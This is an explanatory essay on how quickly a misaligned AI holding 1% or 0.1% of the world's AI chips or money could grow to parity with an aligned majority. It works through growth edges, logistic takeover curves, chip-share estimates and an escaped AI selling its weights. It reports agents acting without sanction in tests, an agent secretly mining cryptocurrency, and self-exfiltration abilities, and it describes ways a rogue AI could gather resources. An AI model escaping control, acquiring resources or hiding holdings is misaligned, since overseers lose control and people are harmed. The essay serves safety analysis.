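# How fast a tiny resource share can overtake a large one: doublings, growth edges and explosive growth

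## The question and the quantities it needs

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system, meaning one that works against the people who built it, may begin with very little, such as a few thousand rented processors or some money, while governments, companies and the AI systems that serve them control everything else. AI safety researchers disagree about how worrying such a small start is, and much of the disagreement is about growth. Suppose that a misaligned AI holds 1% of the world's AI computing power and the aligned side holds the other 99%. The question is whether the misaligned AI's computing power can compound until it equals the aligned side's.

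In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) started from the same split, applied to the world's resources in general. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Mark Xu and Carl Shulman (2021) asked an early version of the question about one escaped AI and the company that had built it. Both posts used invented shares. We can now roughly estimate how much hardware a 1% share would be, and it is a large amount, though small compared with the other 99%. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 added up to about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100 processors. One percent of that is 200,000, which is twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023 and two thirds of Colossus 1, a data centre that the AI company xAI is renting out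 whole to its competitor Anthropic. A 0.1% share would be 20,000.

### What it means for an AI to hold resources

An aligned AI system reliably does what the people responsible for it want. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes alignment in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* as the problem of making AI systems always follow their users' instructions, even if the systems become more powerful than humans. A misaligned system pursues some other goal, which need not be hostile. Christiano's example is an AI that would fill the universe with paperclips. It would collect resources simply because paperclips take resources to make. Milder cases have already occurred. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while trying to finish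 a task that testers had set them.

Here, the *majority* means humans and the AI systems aligned with them, who together hold the larger share. The *challenger* is the small holder whose share may grow, either one misaligned AI or a group of them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's post, wondered how the world would reach a 99-to-1 split, since a general failure of alignment would probably give misaligned systems most of the resources from the start. Shah suggested a world that has mostly solved alignment, but where someone still builds a misaligned AI by accident or on purpose.

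An AI can hold a resource without legal title to it, as long as the AI decides how the resource gets used. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) explains that the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud providers, and an AI with money could do the same. Cryptocurrency is one way for it to get and spend money without a bank. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported a small case in which an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, and the attempt set off the team's security alarms.

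The third thing an AI can hold is copies of itself. A model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who can load that file onto suitable chips has another working copy. The number of copies compounds when copies do paid work and use the earnings to rent chips that run more copies. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Stickland and colleagues, covers the abilities an AI would need to do this unaided: obtaining resources, getting its weights out of its developer's hands, installing itself on new machines, and staying there for long periods. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best-scoring models were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto machines and keeping their access. Those tests used simplified, controlled environments. They are also more than a year old, and scores on several of the abilities were already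 rising.

### Shares, gaps and growth

A *resource share* is the fraction of a given resource's total that one side holds. In the opening question, the challenger's share is 1%. *Parity* is the moment when both sides hold equal amounts, 50% each. The *gap ratio* is the majority's holdings divided by the challenger's. It is 99 when the challenger has 1%, 999 when the challenger has 0.1%, and 1 at parity.

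Two more quantities describe how holdings change. A *growth rate* is how fast a holding grows per year, and the *growth edge* is the challenger's growth rate minus the majority's. If the challenger's holdings quadruple each year while the majority's triple, the two rates are 1.39 and 1.10 and the edge is 0.29 (the scale is explained below). These figures are illustrative, but they resemble a real case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and that the world's stock tripled during 2025. OpenAI did this in the open, with investors' money and willing suppliers, and its share reached 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips. Its record is evidence that one holder can outgrow the rest for a while, but it is much weaker evidence about a holder that has to hide.

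*Doubling time* is how long a holding takes to double at its current rate. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is the same as doubling every nine months. (They were counting new chips. The total stock can grow at a different pace.)

It is easy to watch the wrong one of these numbers. In the following illustration both sides triple every year for five years.

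- At the start: challenger 1, majority 99, challenger's share 1%.
- Five years later: challenger 243, majority 24,057, challenger's share 1%.

The challenger ends with more than twice what the majority had at the start, but its share is unchanged. If it quadruples each year instead, it reaches 1,024 against the same 24,057, a share of 4.1%. It would also reach 4.1% if the majority didn't grow and the challenger grew by a third each year, because in both cases the ratio of the challenger's resources to the majority's grows by a factor of 4/3 annually. Changes in the share depend only on how fast one side grows relative to the other, so even explosive growth, meaning growth of world output above 30% a year, would leave the shares unchanged if both sides took part in it equally.

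### Annual percentages and continuous rates

People usually state growth as an annual percentage, so a holding that goes from 100 to 110 in a year has grown by 10%. Because such percentages are awkward to subtract from one another, growth rates here are continuous unless otherwise noted. Continuous rates, also called logarithmic rates, can be subtracted safely. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the number by which the holding multiplies in a year, so a holding that triples has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. The doubling time in years is ln 2, or about 0.693, divided by the continuous rate.

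| Annual growth | Multiplies each year by | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 0.030 | 23.4 years |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.262 | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 2 | 0.693 | 1 year |
| 150% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 9 months |
| 200% | 3 | 1.099 | 7.6 months |
| 300% | 4 | 1.386 | 6 months |

The reason for preferring continuous rates is visible in the formula for the race itself. Let the challenger start with C and grow at rate c, and let the majority start with M and grow at rate m. After t years the challenger's holdings, divided by the majority's, come to

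(C / M) × e^((c − m) × t)

where e is about 2.718. The two rates appear only as the difference c − m, the growth edge.

Using annual percentages in this formula instead of continuous growth rates overstates the edge. If the challenger quadruples its holdings each year while the majority triples its own, their annual growth rates are 300% and 200%. Subtracting these gives an edge of 1.00, but the true edge is 0.29. The challenger's holdings would seem to double relative to the majority's about every eight months, when doubling would really take 2.4 years. The error is small at everyday growth rates. For 10% against 5% a year, the percentages give an edge of 0.050 and the continuous rates give 0.047. It becomes serious at the growth rates that people discuss for AI. A related mistake is to read "300% growth" as tripling rather than quadrupling.

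The challenger's growth also has to be compared with everyone else's. Published figures often give growth for the whole world, including the challenger. In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After about five years and seven months it would pass 100%, so the two rates cannot both last. The growth edge avoids this problem because it compares the challenger only with everyone else. In the first year everyone else grows 2.75-fold, so the edge starts at 0.37, compared with 0.29 if the world total is used. For a challenger with a 1% share the correction is tiny, since everyone else then grows 2.99-fold.

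### Two intuitions

One common reaction to the opening question is that compounding makes small starts dangerous. A 99-fold lead is fewer than seven doublings, and a 999-fold lead is about ten, so a challenger that starts ten times smaller needs only three or four extra doublings. Any positive growth edge closes any gap if it lasts long enough. There is also reason to expect a misaligned AI to have an edge, because it avoids the alignment tax, the fraction of performance or return that its rivals give up to keep their systems aligned, and it may have nothing to spend its income on except further growth. Christiano grants some of this. If the AI put everything into influencing the long-run future and humans put in only a tenth of what they had, he would not be surprised to see the AI's 1% of resources turn into 10% of the influence. However, he counts that as a one-time gain rather than an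 edge that persists year after year.

The opposite reaction is that a hundredfold or thousandfold lead is almost impossible to overcome. In Xu and Shulman's scenario, an escaped AI starts out against a company that has between a hundred and a million times its resources and can also put all of them to work. Christiano, drawing on an argument by Jessica Taylor, divides the majority into 99 groups, each as big as the challenger. If every group gains influence as effectively as the challenger does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the challenger, and the majority keeps its 99%. The argument depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use, a similarly sized group of humans could use a comparable one to gain similar influence. The majority can also stop a minority instead of copying it. Shah thought that a majority with 99%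 of the resources would probably keep at least that share, provided that it had solved alignment and was not fighting within itself.

Christiano says that the assumption is not really true, only close enough to act on, and he lists eleven ways in which it could fail. His readers were more doubtful. Twenty-three of them entered a probability that it is a good enough approximation, and their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. They were a self-selected group on a specialist forum, so the median means little, but the spread suggests that people who have thought hard about the problem still disagree. Some critics reject the accounting altogether. Donald Hobson, commenting on Xu and Shulman, objected that patient reinvestment is not the only way to gain resources, because a clever adversary can steal them, or turn them to its own use while leaving them nominally in their owner's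 hands.

Hobson's objection is a reason to count theft separately from growth, as a later step does. Apart from that objection, the two sides could accept all the arithmetic above and still disagree, because it does not establish whether the challenger has a growth edge, how large the edge is or how many years it lasts. Those are questions of fact, and whether a 99-fold lead is safe depends on the answers.

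An estimator therefore starts by choosing a resource and measuring the challenger's share of it. They then set the majority's growth rate and estimate the challenger's edge, meaning how much faster it grows, and check that edge against cases in which a small holder overtook a large one. They use these numbers to calculate the time to parity and compare it with how long the edge could plausibly last. Finally, they allow for resources that leak to the challenger, resources that the majority finds and takes away, and the uncertainty in every figure.

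## Calculating the time to parity

The challenger reaches parity when the gap ratio falls to 1. If the growth edge stays constant, the time this takes depends only on the starting gap ratio and the size of the edge.

### From the gap ratio to a date

The formula for the race divides the challenger's holdings by the majority's. Turned upside down, it gives the gap ratio after t years:

gap ratio = (M / C) × e^(−(c − m) × t)

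M / C is the starting gap ratio and c − m is the growth edge, so the gap ratio shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the edge. An edge of 0.10 takes about 9.5% off it every year, whether it stands at 999 or at 2. At parity the gap ratio is 1. Writing T for the time this takes, and moving the exponential to the other side, gives

e^(growth edge × T) = starting gap ratio

Taking natural logarithms and dividing by the edge leaves the formula:

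T = ln(starting gap ratio) / growth edge

For a challenger with 1%, the gap ratio is 99 and its logarithm is 4.60. With an edge of 0.10 a year, parity is 46 years away. If the challenger quadruples each year while the majority triples, the edge is 0.288 and parity comes after 16 years. As a check, sixteen quadruplings turn 1 unit into about 4.29 billion, and sixteen triplings turn 99 units into about 4.26 billion.

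That would be an absurd forecast for computing power, because the majority would have to grow 43-million-fold in those 16 years. But a challenger growing by a third a year against a majority that stays the same size would also need 16 years to reach parity.

With no edge there is no parity date, and with a negative edge the gap widens.

Biologists use the same equation to follow one type of organism as it displaces another. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (Valaška and Boďová, 2026) applies it to two variants of a virus. When both variants grow exponentially, the logarithm of the ratio of the newcomer's numbers to the resident's rises in a straight line, and the slope is the difference between their growth rates. When the Delta variant of the COVID-19 virus displaced Alpha in the United Kingdom, the slope was 0.107 per day. When Omicron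 displaced Delta, it was 0.237 per day. Dividing 4.60 by these slopes gives the time to climb from 1% to 50%, which is 43 days for Delta and 19 days for Omicron.

The answer comes out in days because the edge was per day. If a model measures time in other units, the answer has to be converted. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat each family of AI models as a lineage, measure its size in computing power, and count time in cycles of training and deployment that last from three months to a year. In one of their examples, aligned systems give up 5% of their resources in each cycle to serve humans, self-directed systems spend everything on copying themselves, and humans help both kinds equally. If shocks are rare, the self-directed lineage has an edge of about 0.051 per cycle. Starting from 1%, it would need 90 cycles to draw level with an aligned majority,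 which would take roughly 22 to 90 years, depending on the length of a cycle.

Lo and Zhao also allow for shocks, such as a hardware failure that hits every copy in a lineage at once. They prove that the average time to overtake is then at least the logarithm of the initial disadvantage divided by the growth advantage. The average can exceed this minimum because growth in their model comes in whole cycles, so a lineage has usually overshot parity slightly by the time it catches up. Individual races can end much earlier or later than the average. The effect of the growth advantage on the logarithm of the ratio grows in proportion to the number of cycles, but the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number, so chance matters most in short races with small growth advantages.

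### Counting in doublings

Logarithms are convenient for calculating, but doublings are easier to picture. A *relative doubling* is a doubling of the challenger's holdings measured against the majority's, which is the same as a halving of the gap ratio. From a 1% share, parity takes 6.6 of them, because 2 multiplied by itself 6.6 times is 99. The formula then reads:

T = relative doublings needed × years per relative doubling

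The number of years per relative doubling is 0.693 divided by the edge. It can also be calculated from how often each side doubles. A challenger that quadruples each year doubles twice a year, and a majority that triples each year doubles 1.58 times. The challenger therefore gains 0.42 relative doublings a year, so each one takes 2.4 years. At that rate, 6.6 relative doublings take 16 years, as before.

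Multiplying 6.6 by the challenger's doubling time of six months gives the correct time to parity only if the majority does not grow. In this illustration, the result of 3.3 years is too short, because the majority grows 38-fold in that time.

| Starting share | Gap ratio | Relative doublings to parity | Years to parity at an edge of 0.10 | Years to parity if the challenger quadruples yearly and the majority triples |
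|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.2 | 22 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 99 | 6.6 | 46 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10.0 | 69 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 13.3 | 92 | 32 |

Each tenfold cut in the starting share adds only about 3.3 relative doublings. The step from 10% to 1% adds slightly more, because the ratio of the larger share to the smaller rises elevenfold. A challenger that starts with 0.1% takes only about 50% longer to reach parity than one that starts with 1%.

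The growth edge affects the time to parity much more than the starting share does, since halving the edge doubles the wait. If an investigator finds only half of the challenger's chips, the estimated starting share is half its true value, which adds one relative doubling. In the quadrupling illustration, that error would put the expected date of parity 2.4 years too late. Estimating the edge at half its true value would put it 16 years too late. An investigator with limited time should therefore spend most of it on estimating the edge.

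Late information has a similar effect to incomplete information. Valaška and Boďová show that if both sides grow at constant rates, a delay in observing one of them shifts the line up or down but does not change its slope. If news of the challenger's chips arrives six months late and the challenger quadruples each year, the investigator sees half the chips but still measures the right edge. If growth rates change over time, a different delay for each side can bias the measured edge. In their simulations, the points could still lie close to a straight line when this happened, so a good fit to past shares is weaker evidence for the edge than it looks.

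### Working back from a deadline

Judging whether a growth rate is believable is often easier than guessing the rate itself. An estimator can pick a deadline T years away, calculate how fast the challenger would have to grow to meet it, and ask whether anything could grow that fast. Each year, the challenger must outgrow the majority by a factor equal to the starting gap ratio raised to the power 1/T. The natural logarithm of that factor is the edge.

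| Years to parity | From 1%: yearly factor | From 1%: edge | From 0.1%: yearly factor | From 0.1%: edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.60 | 999 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.53 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 4.0 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

These factors multiply the majority's own growth. To get from 1% to parity in five years, the challenger must multiply its holdings by about 2.6 each year if the majority grows 3% a year, and by about 7.5 if the majority triples each year.

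As a rough comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold a year. Relative to everyone else's growth, that is a factor of about 1.4 a year. This isn't enough to take a 1% holder to parity within ten years, even if the holder sustained it throughout.

The starting share matters most when the deadline is short. With one year to go, a challenger with 0.1% needs ten times the growth factor that a challenger with 1% needs. With ten years to go, it needs an annual factor of 2.0 instead of 1.6, because spreading the tenfold gap over ten years raises each year's factor by only 26%.

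The edge need not be the same every year, either. The two sides reach parity when the yearly edges add up to 4.60 (or 6.91 from a 0.1% start). Suppose a challenger starts at 1% with an edge of 0.46, which would bring parity in ten years. After five years, it has covered half the distance in logarithms. If its edge then halves, the other half takes ten years instead of five, and parity comes after 15 years. If the edge disappears at that point instead, the challenger stays at about 9%. The total is harder to work out in advance when the edge depends on how big each side has become, because the holdings then affect the growth rates.

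### The S-shaped path of the share

Under a constant edge the ratio between the two sides changes at a steady pace, but the challenger's percentage share does not. It follows an S-shaped curve, the *logistic* curve:

share = 1 / (1 + starting gap ratio × e^(−growth edge × t))

For the challenger that starts at 1% and quadruples each year while the majority triples, the curve runs like this:

| Year | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
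|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1% | 3% | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

Halfway through the time to parity, the challenger still has only 9%. A smaller starting share makes this slow early period longer. From 0.1%, about two thirds of the time to parity passes before the share reaches 10%. The climb after that looks sudden, although nothing about the challenger has changed. The share rises at a rate of edge × share × (1 − share), which in this illustration is 0.3 percentage points a year at the start and about 7 at parity. Someone who watched only the percentage could easily mistake the middle of the curve for a breakthrough. On a logarithmic plot of the gap ratio, the same history is a straight line whose slope is visible from the first few years.

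The curve is symmetric about parity. A challenger must close a 99-fold gap to grow from 1% to 50%, then open an equally large one to reach 99%. Each stage takes 6.6 relative doublings and so, at a constant edge, the same number of years. A former majority that has just slipped below half therefore takes as long to shrink to 1% as the challenger took to catch up from 1%.

Real takeovers have often followed this curve. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) discusses earlier work by Fisher and Pry on 17 cases of a new product displacing an old one. When Fisher and Pry plotted the ratio of the new product's market share to the old one's on a logarithmic scale, they got close to a straight line in a wide range of industries. Their "takeover time", the time the new product took to go from 10% to 90% of the market, ranged from about 8 years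 for detergents displacing soap in Japan to 58 years for synthetic rubber displacing natural rubber. Over that time the ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the growth edge is ln 81, or 4.39, divided by the takeover time. That gives about 0.53 a year for the detergents and 0.08 for the rubber.

The market shares were much steadier than total production, as the formula implies, because a boom or slump that hits both products equally cancels out of the ratio. Rubber strayed furthest from the line. Peterka and Fleck attribute this to the Second World War, when a large effort went into promoting synthetic rubber, so a deliberate push can change a growth edge partway through a takeover. The 17 cases are good evidence about the shape of a takeover, but they can't show how often a small newcomer gets that far, because all of them are substitutions that were complete or well under way.

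Virus variants provide faster examples. *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues, 2022) describes two from the United States. Delta went from 1% of infections to more than half in 8 weeks and to 99% in 18, where exact symmetry would have meant 16. Omicron passed half after 2 weeks but took 6 to reach 99%, where symmetry would have meant 4. Part of the mismatch may be rounding, because weekly figures are coarse for growth that fast.

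In England, though, Omicron's growth edge over Delta changed over time. Paton, Overton and Ward (2022), in *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England*, found that the rate at which Omicron was replacing Delta fell by about 54% between 14 and 15 December 2021. Projecting the early December edge forward would have predicted a faster replacement than actually occurred.

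### The rogue hedge-fund employee

Xu and Shulman illustrate the difficulty of catching up with a story about money. An employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund goes rogue with $100 million, about 10,000 times less than the fund has. Even if unethical business practices gave the employee a "2x higher yearly growth rate", they write, it would take 13 years to have a similar amount of capital. (They go on to argue that what the employee knows may be worth far more than the cash, which is a point about what to count as the starting share.)

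A commenter called Hoagy got a very different answer. Hoagy calculated that if the fund earns 5% a year and the employee earns 10%, the two are equal after ln(10,000) / ln(1.05), or 189 years.

Both calculations start with the natural logarithm of the same 10,000-fold gap, 9.21, but divide it by different growth edges. Thirteen years is right if the employee's wealth *relative to the fund's* doubles every year, since 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. That happens if the fund stays constant while the employee's wealth doubles each year, or if the fund doubles while the employee's wealth quadruples. But "2x higher yearly growth rate" more naturally means that one percentage is twice the other, and then the answer depends on the percentages.

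| Reading | Fund multiplies yearly by | Employee multiplies yearly by | Growth edge | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wealth doubles each year | 1 | 2 | 0.693 | 13.3 |
| 200% growth against 100% | 2 | 3 | 0.405 | 22.7 |
| 20% growth against 10% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.087 | 106 |
| 10% growth against 5% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.047 | 198 |

The last row is Hoagy's case, which takes 198 years, not 189. *On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) gives the formula for growth in yearly steps, in which the ratio between the two sides is multiplied each year by one side's growth factor divided by the other's. Here that is 1.10 / 1.05, or about 1.048. Hoagy used 1.05, which would be exact if the employee earned 10.25%. If 10% and 5% are continuous rates, the edge is exactly 0.05 and the answer is 184 years. These differences are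 comparatively small, and Hoagy was right about the main point, that returns of an ordinary size would take far longer than 13 years.

Hoagy also pointed out that holdings can grow without any investment return, because other people hand over their capital. The asset manager BlackRock took in so much money that Hoagy finds it easy to imagine swings much faster than a yearly doubling. So 13 years isn't impossible for the employee, but it would probably take a stream of clients and not just better trades. When clients move from the old fund to the new one, the majority's holdings also shrink, which closes the gap faster.

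Evolutionary biologists have made the same mistake with growth rates. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, objected to reporting a mutant's growth rate as a multiple of the ordinary type's. In continuous growth, the *difference* between the rates determines how fast the mutant's share changes. Knowing that the mutant has twice the growth rate isn't enough to calculate that difference without also knowing the slower rate. Six of the nine studies Chevin checked published only ratios, so readers couldn't calculate the speed of the takeover. A ratio of yearly multiplication factors is sufficient, however. If one party's resources triple each year while another's double, the edge is the logarithm of 3/2.

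The edge is best stated as a difference of continuous growth rates, with its unit of time and the majority's rate alongside. If a challenger starts with a 1% share and grows 300% a year while the majority grows 200%, it reaches parity in 16 years, but subtracting the percentages would give less than five.

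## Choosing the resource, the starting share and the finishing line

Before entering a growth rate, anyone making the estimate has to decide which resource to count, how much of it the challenger starts with, and what share would be enough to win. Any of these decisions can change the answer by about 3.3 relative doublings, as much as a tenfold change in the starting share does.

### One actor, several shares

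Chips are the easiest resource to count. To put different chips on one scale, Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Sales*, divides the number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second by the number for an H100. Google's TPUv7 manages about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In these units a 1% share of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, as before, and a 0.1% share is 20,000. (The stock has grown quickly since then, so the same chips would be a smaller share today.)

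According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world in February 2025 had 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, running on 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio, a holding of 200,000 would need about 220 megawatts, as much as 170,000 average American homes. A 0.1% holding would need about 22 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide or spread over many sites.

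The same chips are a much smaller share if the resource is money. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $25,000, so 200,000 of them would cost $5 billion, or about 0.005% of the world's yearly output of a little over $100 trillion. A challenger with 1% of the chips therefore has a share 200 times smaller if the estimator compares the price of its chips with a year's output. That comparison is crude because the chips are a stock and output is a yearly flow. Prices also vary with the buyer. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google pays its suppliers about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which has 93% of an H100's peak computing power, so Google could get the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for under $1 billion.

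Counting AI labour can push the share the other way. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. It projects shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, converts these into a number of processors, and multiplies by the number of agents each processor can run at once. If all the agents used today's best models and worked non-stop, they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips would supply the hours of 8 billion employees, 11 to 57 times as many.

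Suppose the challenger runs the model that takes less compute to run on 1% of those chips, and the majority runs the best models on the other 99%. The challenger would have 10% to 37% of all the agents. It would do a smaller share of the useful work because its agents would be less capable, but someone who counted only agents would think it had nearly caught up.

Capability is even harder to express as a share, because there is no world total to divide by. Epoch AI measures it as a delay. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a delay of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A challenger with very few chips could still have one of the best models. Capability affects how much each chip earns or accomplishes, so it fits better into the growth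 edge, or into a one-time multiplier, than into the starting share.

Chips are usually the best choice for an AI that grows by running more copies of itself, because they limit how many copies it can run. Whatever the resource, both sides' holdings and growth rates have to use the same unit. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An estimator who measured the challenger in agents and the majority in H100-equivalents would find an edge of 0.57 a year even if the two sides had identical chips and bought more at the same pace. Starting from a 1% share, the estimator would wrongly predict parity in eight years.

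### A share of what?

The total also has to be defined. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns about 25% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI rents almost all its chips, so it would hardly appear in a count of owners, although it used 10% to 15% of the working chips. A challenger's share should be counted by use, because control matters here rather than legal title.

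Not every chip sold is running. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The majority also might not use every running chip against the challenger. Companies use many of them to select advertisements and posts for social media feeds, and OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users.

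The next table shows how much this matters for a challenger that is running all its chips. The total includes the challenger's own chips in the first three rows and excludes them in the rest.

| What the challenger has to match | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Gap ratio with 200,000 | Relative doublings with 200,000 | Relative doublings with 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other chips sold | 20 million | 99 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
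| All other running chips (three-month delay) | 16 million | 79 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| All other running chips (six-month delay) | 12 million | 59 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Five leading AI developers | 6.1 million | 31 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 8.7 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| OpenAI's research half | 0.87 million | 4.4 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The choice of row matters more here than measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, which changes the 3.1 doublings to between 2.6 and 3.4. Moving from OpenAI to the whole world adds 3.5 doublings.

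The right row depends on who would respond. If the challenger wants to do better AI research than one company while everyone else ignores it, its chips should be compared with that company's research chips. If governments and companies noticed the challenger and treated it as an emergency, they could redirect chips that now serve advertisements, so the whole stock of chips would count. The first row therefore applies if the majority reacts completely, and the last applies if it hardly reacts. A reaction somewhere in between is more likely, and it could change partway through.

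A small challenger's share could also be smaller than the error in estimates of the world's computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips. In October, it used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in China. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but a factor of two is a large discrepancy for a whole country. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even if those were all A100s, which are older and slower, they would add up to more than 30,000 H100-equivalents. A 0.1% holding is smaller than that, so nobody could find it by subtracting everyone else's chips from the world total.

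### The weights as part of the starting share

So far, the challenger's holdings have been things it has to acquire. Xu and Shulman use their story of the rogue hedge-fund employee to argue that counting only these leaves out the most valuable asset. A hedge fund is valuable because it can beat the market, which takes trading strategies as well as money. An employee who knows the strategies can sell them to other funds. Xu and Shulman guess that this employee carries away a share of the fund's wealth closer to 10% than to the 0.01% that the cash represents.

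That would cut the number of relative doublings needed to reach parity from 13.3 to 3.2. If the employee's wealth doubled every year relative to the fund's, parity would take about three years instead of thirteen.

The AI version of the story has a company called Alpha, which spends $1 trillion to train an AI called Alice. Alice copies itself onto the internet. It leaves Alpha's data centres and customers behind, but it has its own weights, which are Alpha's main product. A second company, Beta, would like to sell the same services and doesn't have such a model. Xu and Shulman estimate what Beta would pay:

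1. A monopoly on Alice's weights is worth one to three times what they cost to produce, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion.
2. With two sellers competing, total profits fall by half, to between $500 billion and $1.5 trillion.
3. Beta expects to win 10% to 50% of the market, so the weights are worth $50 billion to $750 billion to it.

Xu and Shulman give the range as $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. Their lower figure accounts for both the halved profits and Beta's partial share of the market, but their upper figure accounts for only one. Even the corrected maximum is three quarters of the cost of training Alice.

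The weakest step is the assumption that competition would halve profits. Ben Pace, commenting on the post, pointed out that competition between two companies can often cut profits by much more than half, because each can keep undercutting the other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure, but that in theory perfect competition would push the price down to the cost of supplying one more customer, which is very low for software. He had looked briefly for data on what happens when a monopoly ends but found none. If profits fell by 95% instead of by half, the same calculation would give $5 billion to $75 billion.

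The weights would also lose value quickly. Going by the delays above, a model equal to today's best will be free to download in a few months, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Alice would have to sell soon, and to a buyer willing to deal with a runaway AI and risk a lawsuit from Alpha. Xu and Shulman allow for this but note that some buyers would have a special reason to pay, such as a company in a country that export controls have cut off from Alpha's technology.

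Weights also differ from money in that a seller can keep them. When Alice sells Beta a copy, Alpha still has the original. Alice gains cash, but the majority gains a second company with a powerful model. This matters less if Beta's copy shares Alice's goals and secretly works for Alice, because the sale then spreads the challenger onto Beta's hardware.

The 10% in the hedge-fund story is a share of one firm, and the calculation for Alice compares her price with Alpha's spending, so neither figure is a share of the world. Xu and Shulman fill this gap with Christiano's argument about investors. Anyone able to raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker one that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits for six months. If investors anticipate this, they keep bidding up the price of chips and researchers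 until a training run returns perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty times. Spending on training would then grow to a substantial part of the world's wealth, and so would the value of the weights. If investors don't anticipate it, the argument implies a much smaller share.

Beta's price is between 5% and 75% of the cost of training. Suppose the training run cost as much as 2% of the world's AI chips. Alice could then buy between 0.1% and 1.5% of those chips with the money from the sale. If the run cost as much as 20%, she could buy between 1% and 15%. She could therefore start with 10% of the world's AI chips, but only if a single training run is huge compared with everything else and the buyer pays well.

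Alice could instead keep the weights private, run them on rented chips and sell the work. The value of the weights then appears as higher income per chip, which belongs in the growth edge. Counting that income in the starting share as well would overstate the challenger's strength.

### Finishing lines other than parity

Nothing special happens when the challenger's share passes 50%. The formula works for any other finishing line if the starting gap ratio is divided by the gap ratio at that line before the logarithm is taken. At a 10% share, the majority holds nine times as much as the challenger, so a challenger starting from 1% must cut the gap ratio from 99 to 9. This is a factor of 11, which takes 3.5 relative doublings. The last two columns show the illustrative race in which the challenger quadruples each year and the majority triples.

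| Finishing line | Relative doublings from 1% | Relative doublings from 0.1% | Years from 1% | Years from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 6.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12 | 20 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 10.0 | 16 | 24 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 13.1 | 24 | 32 |

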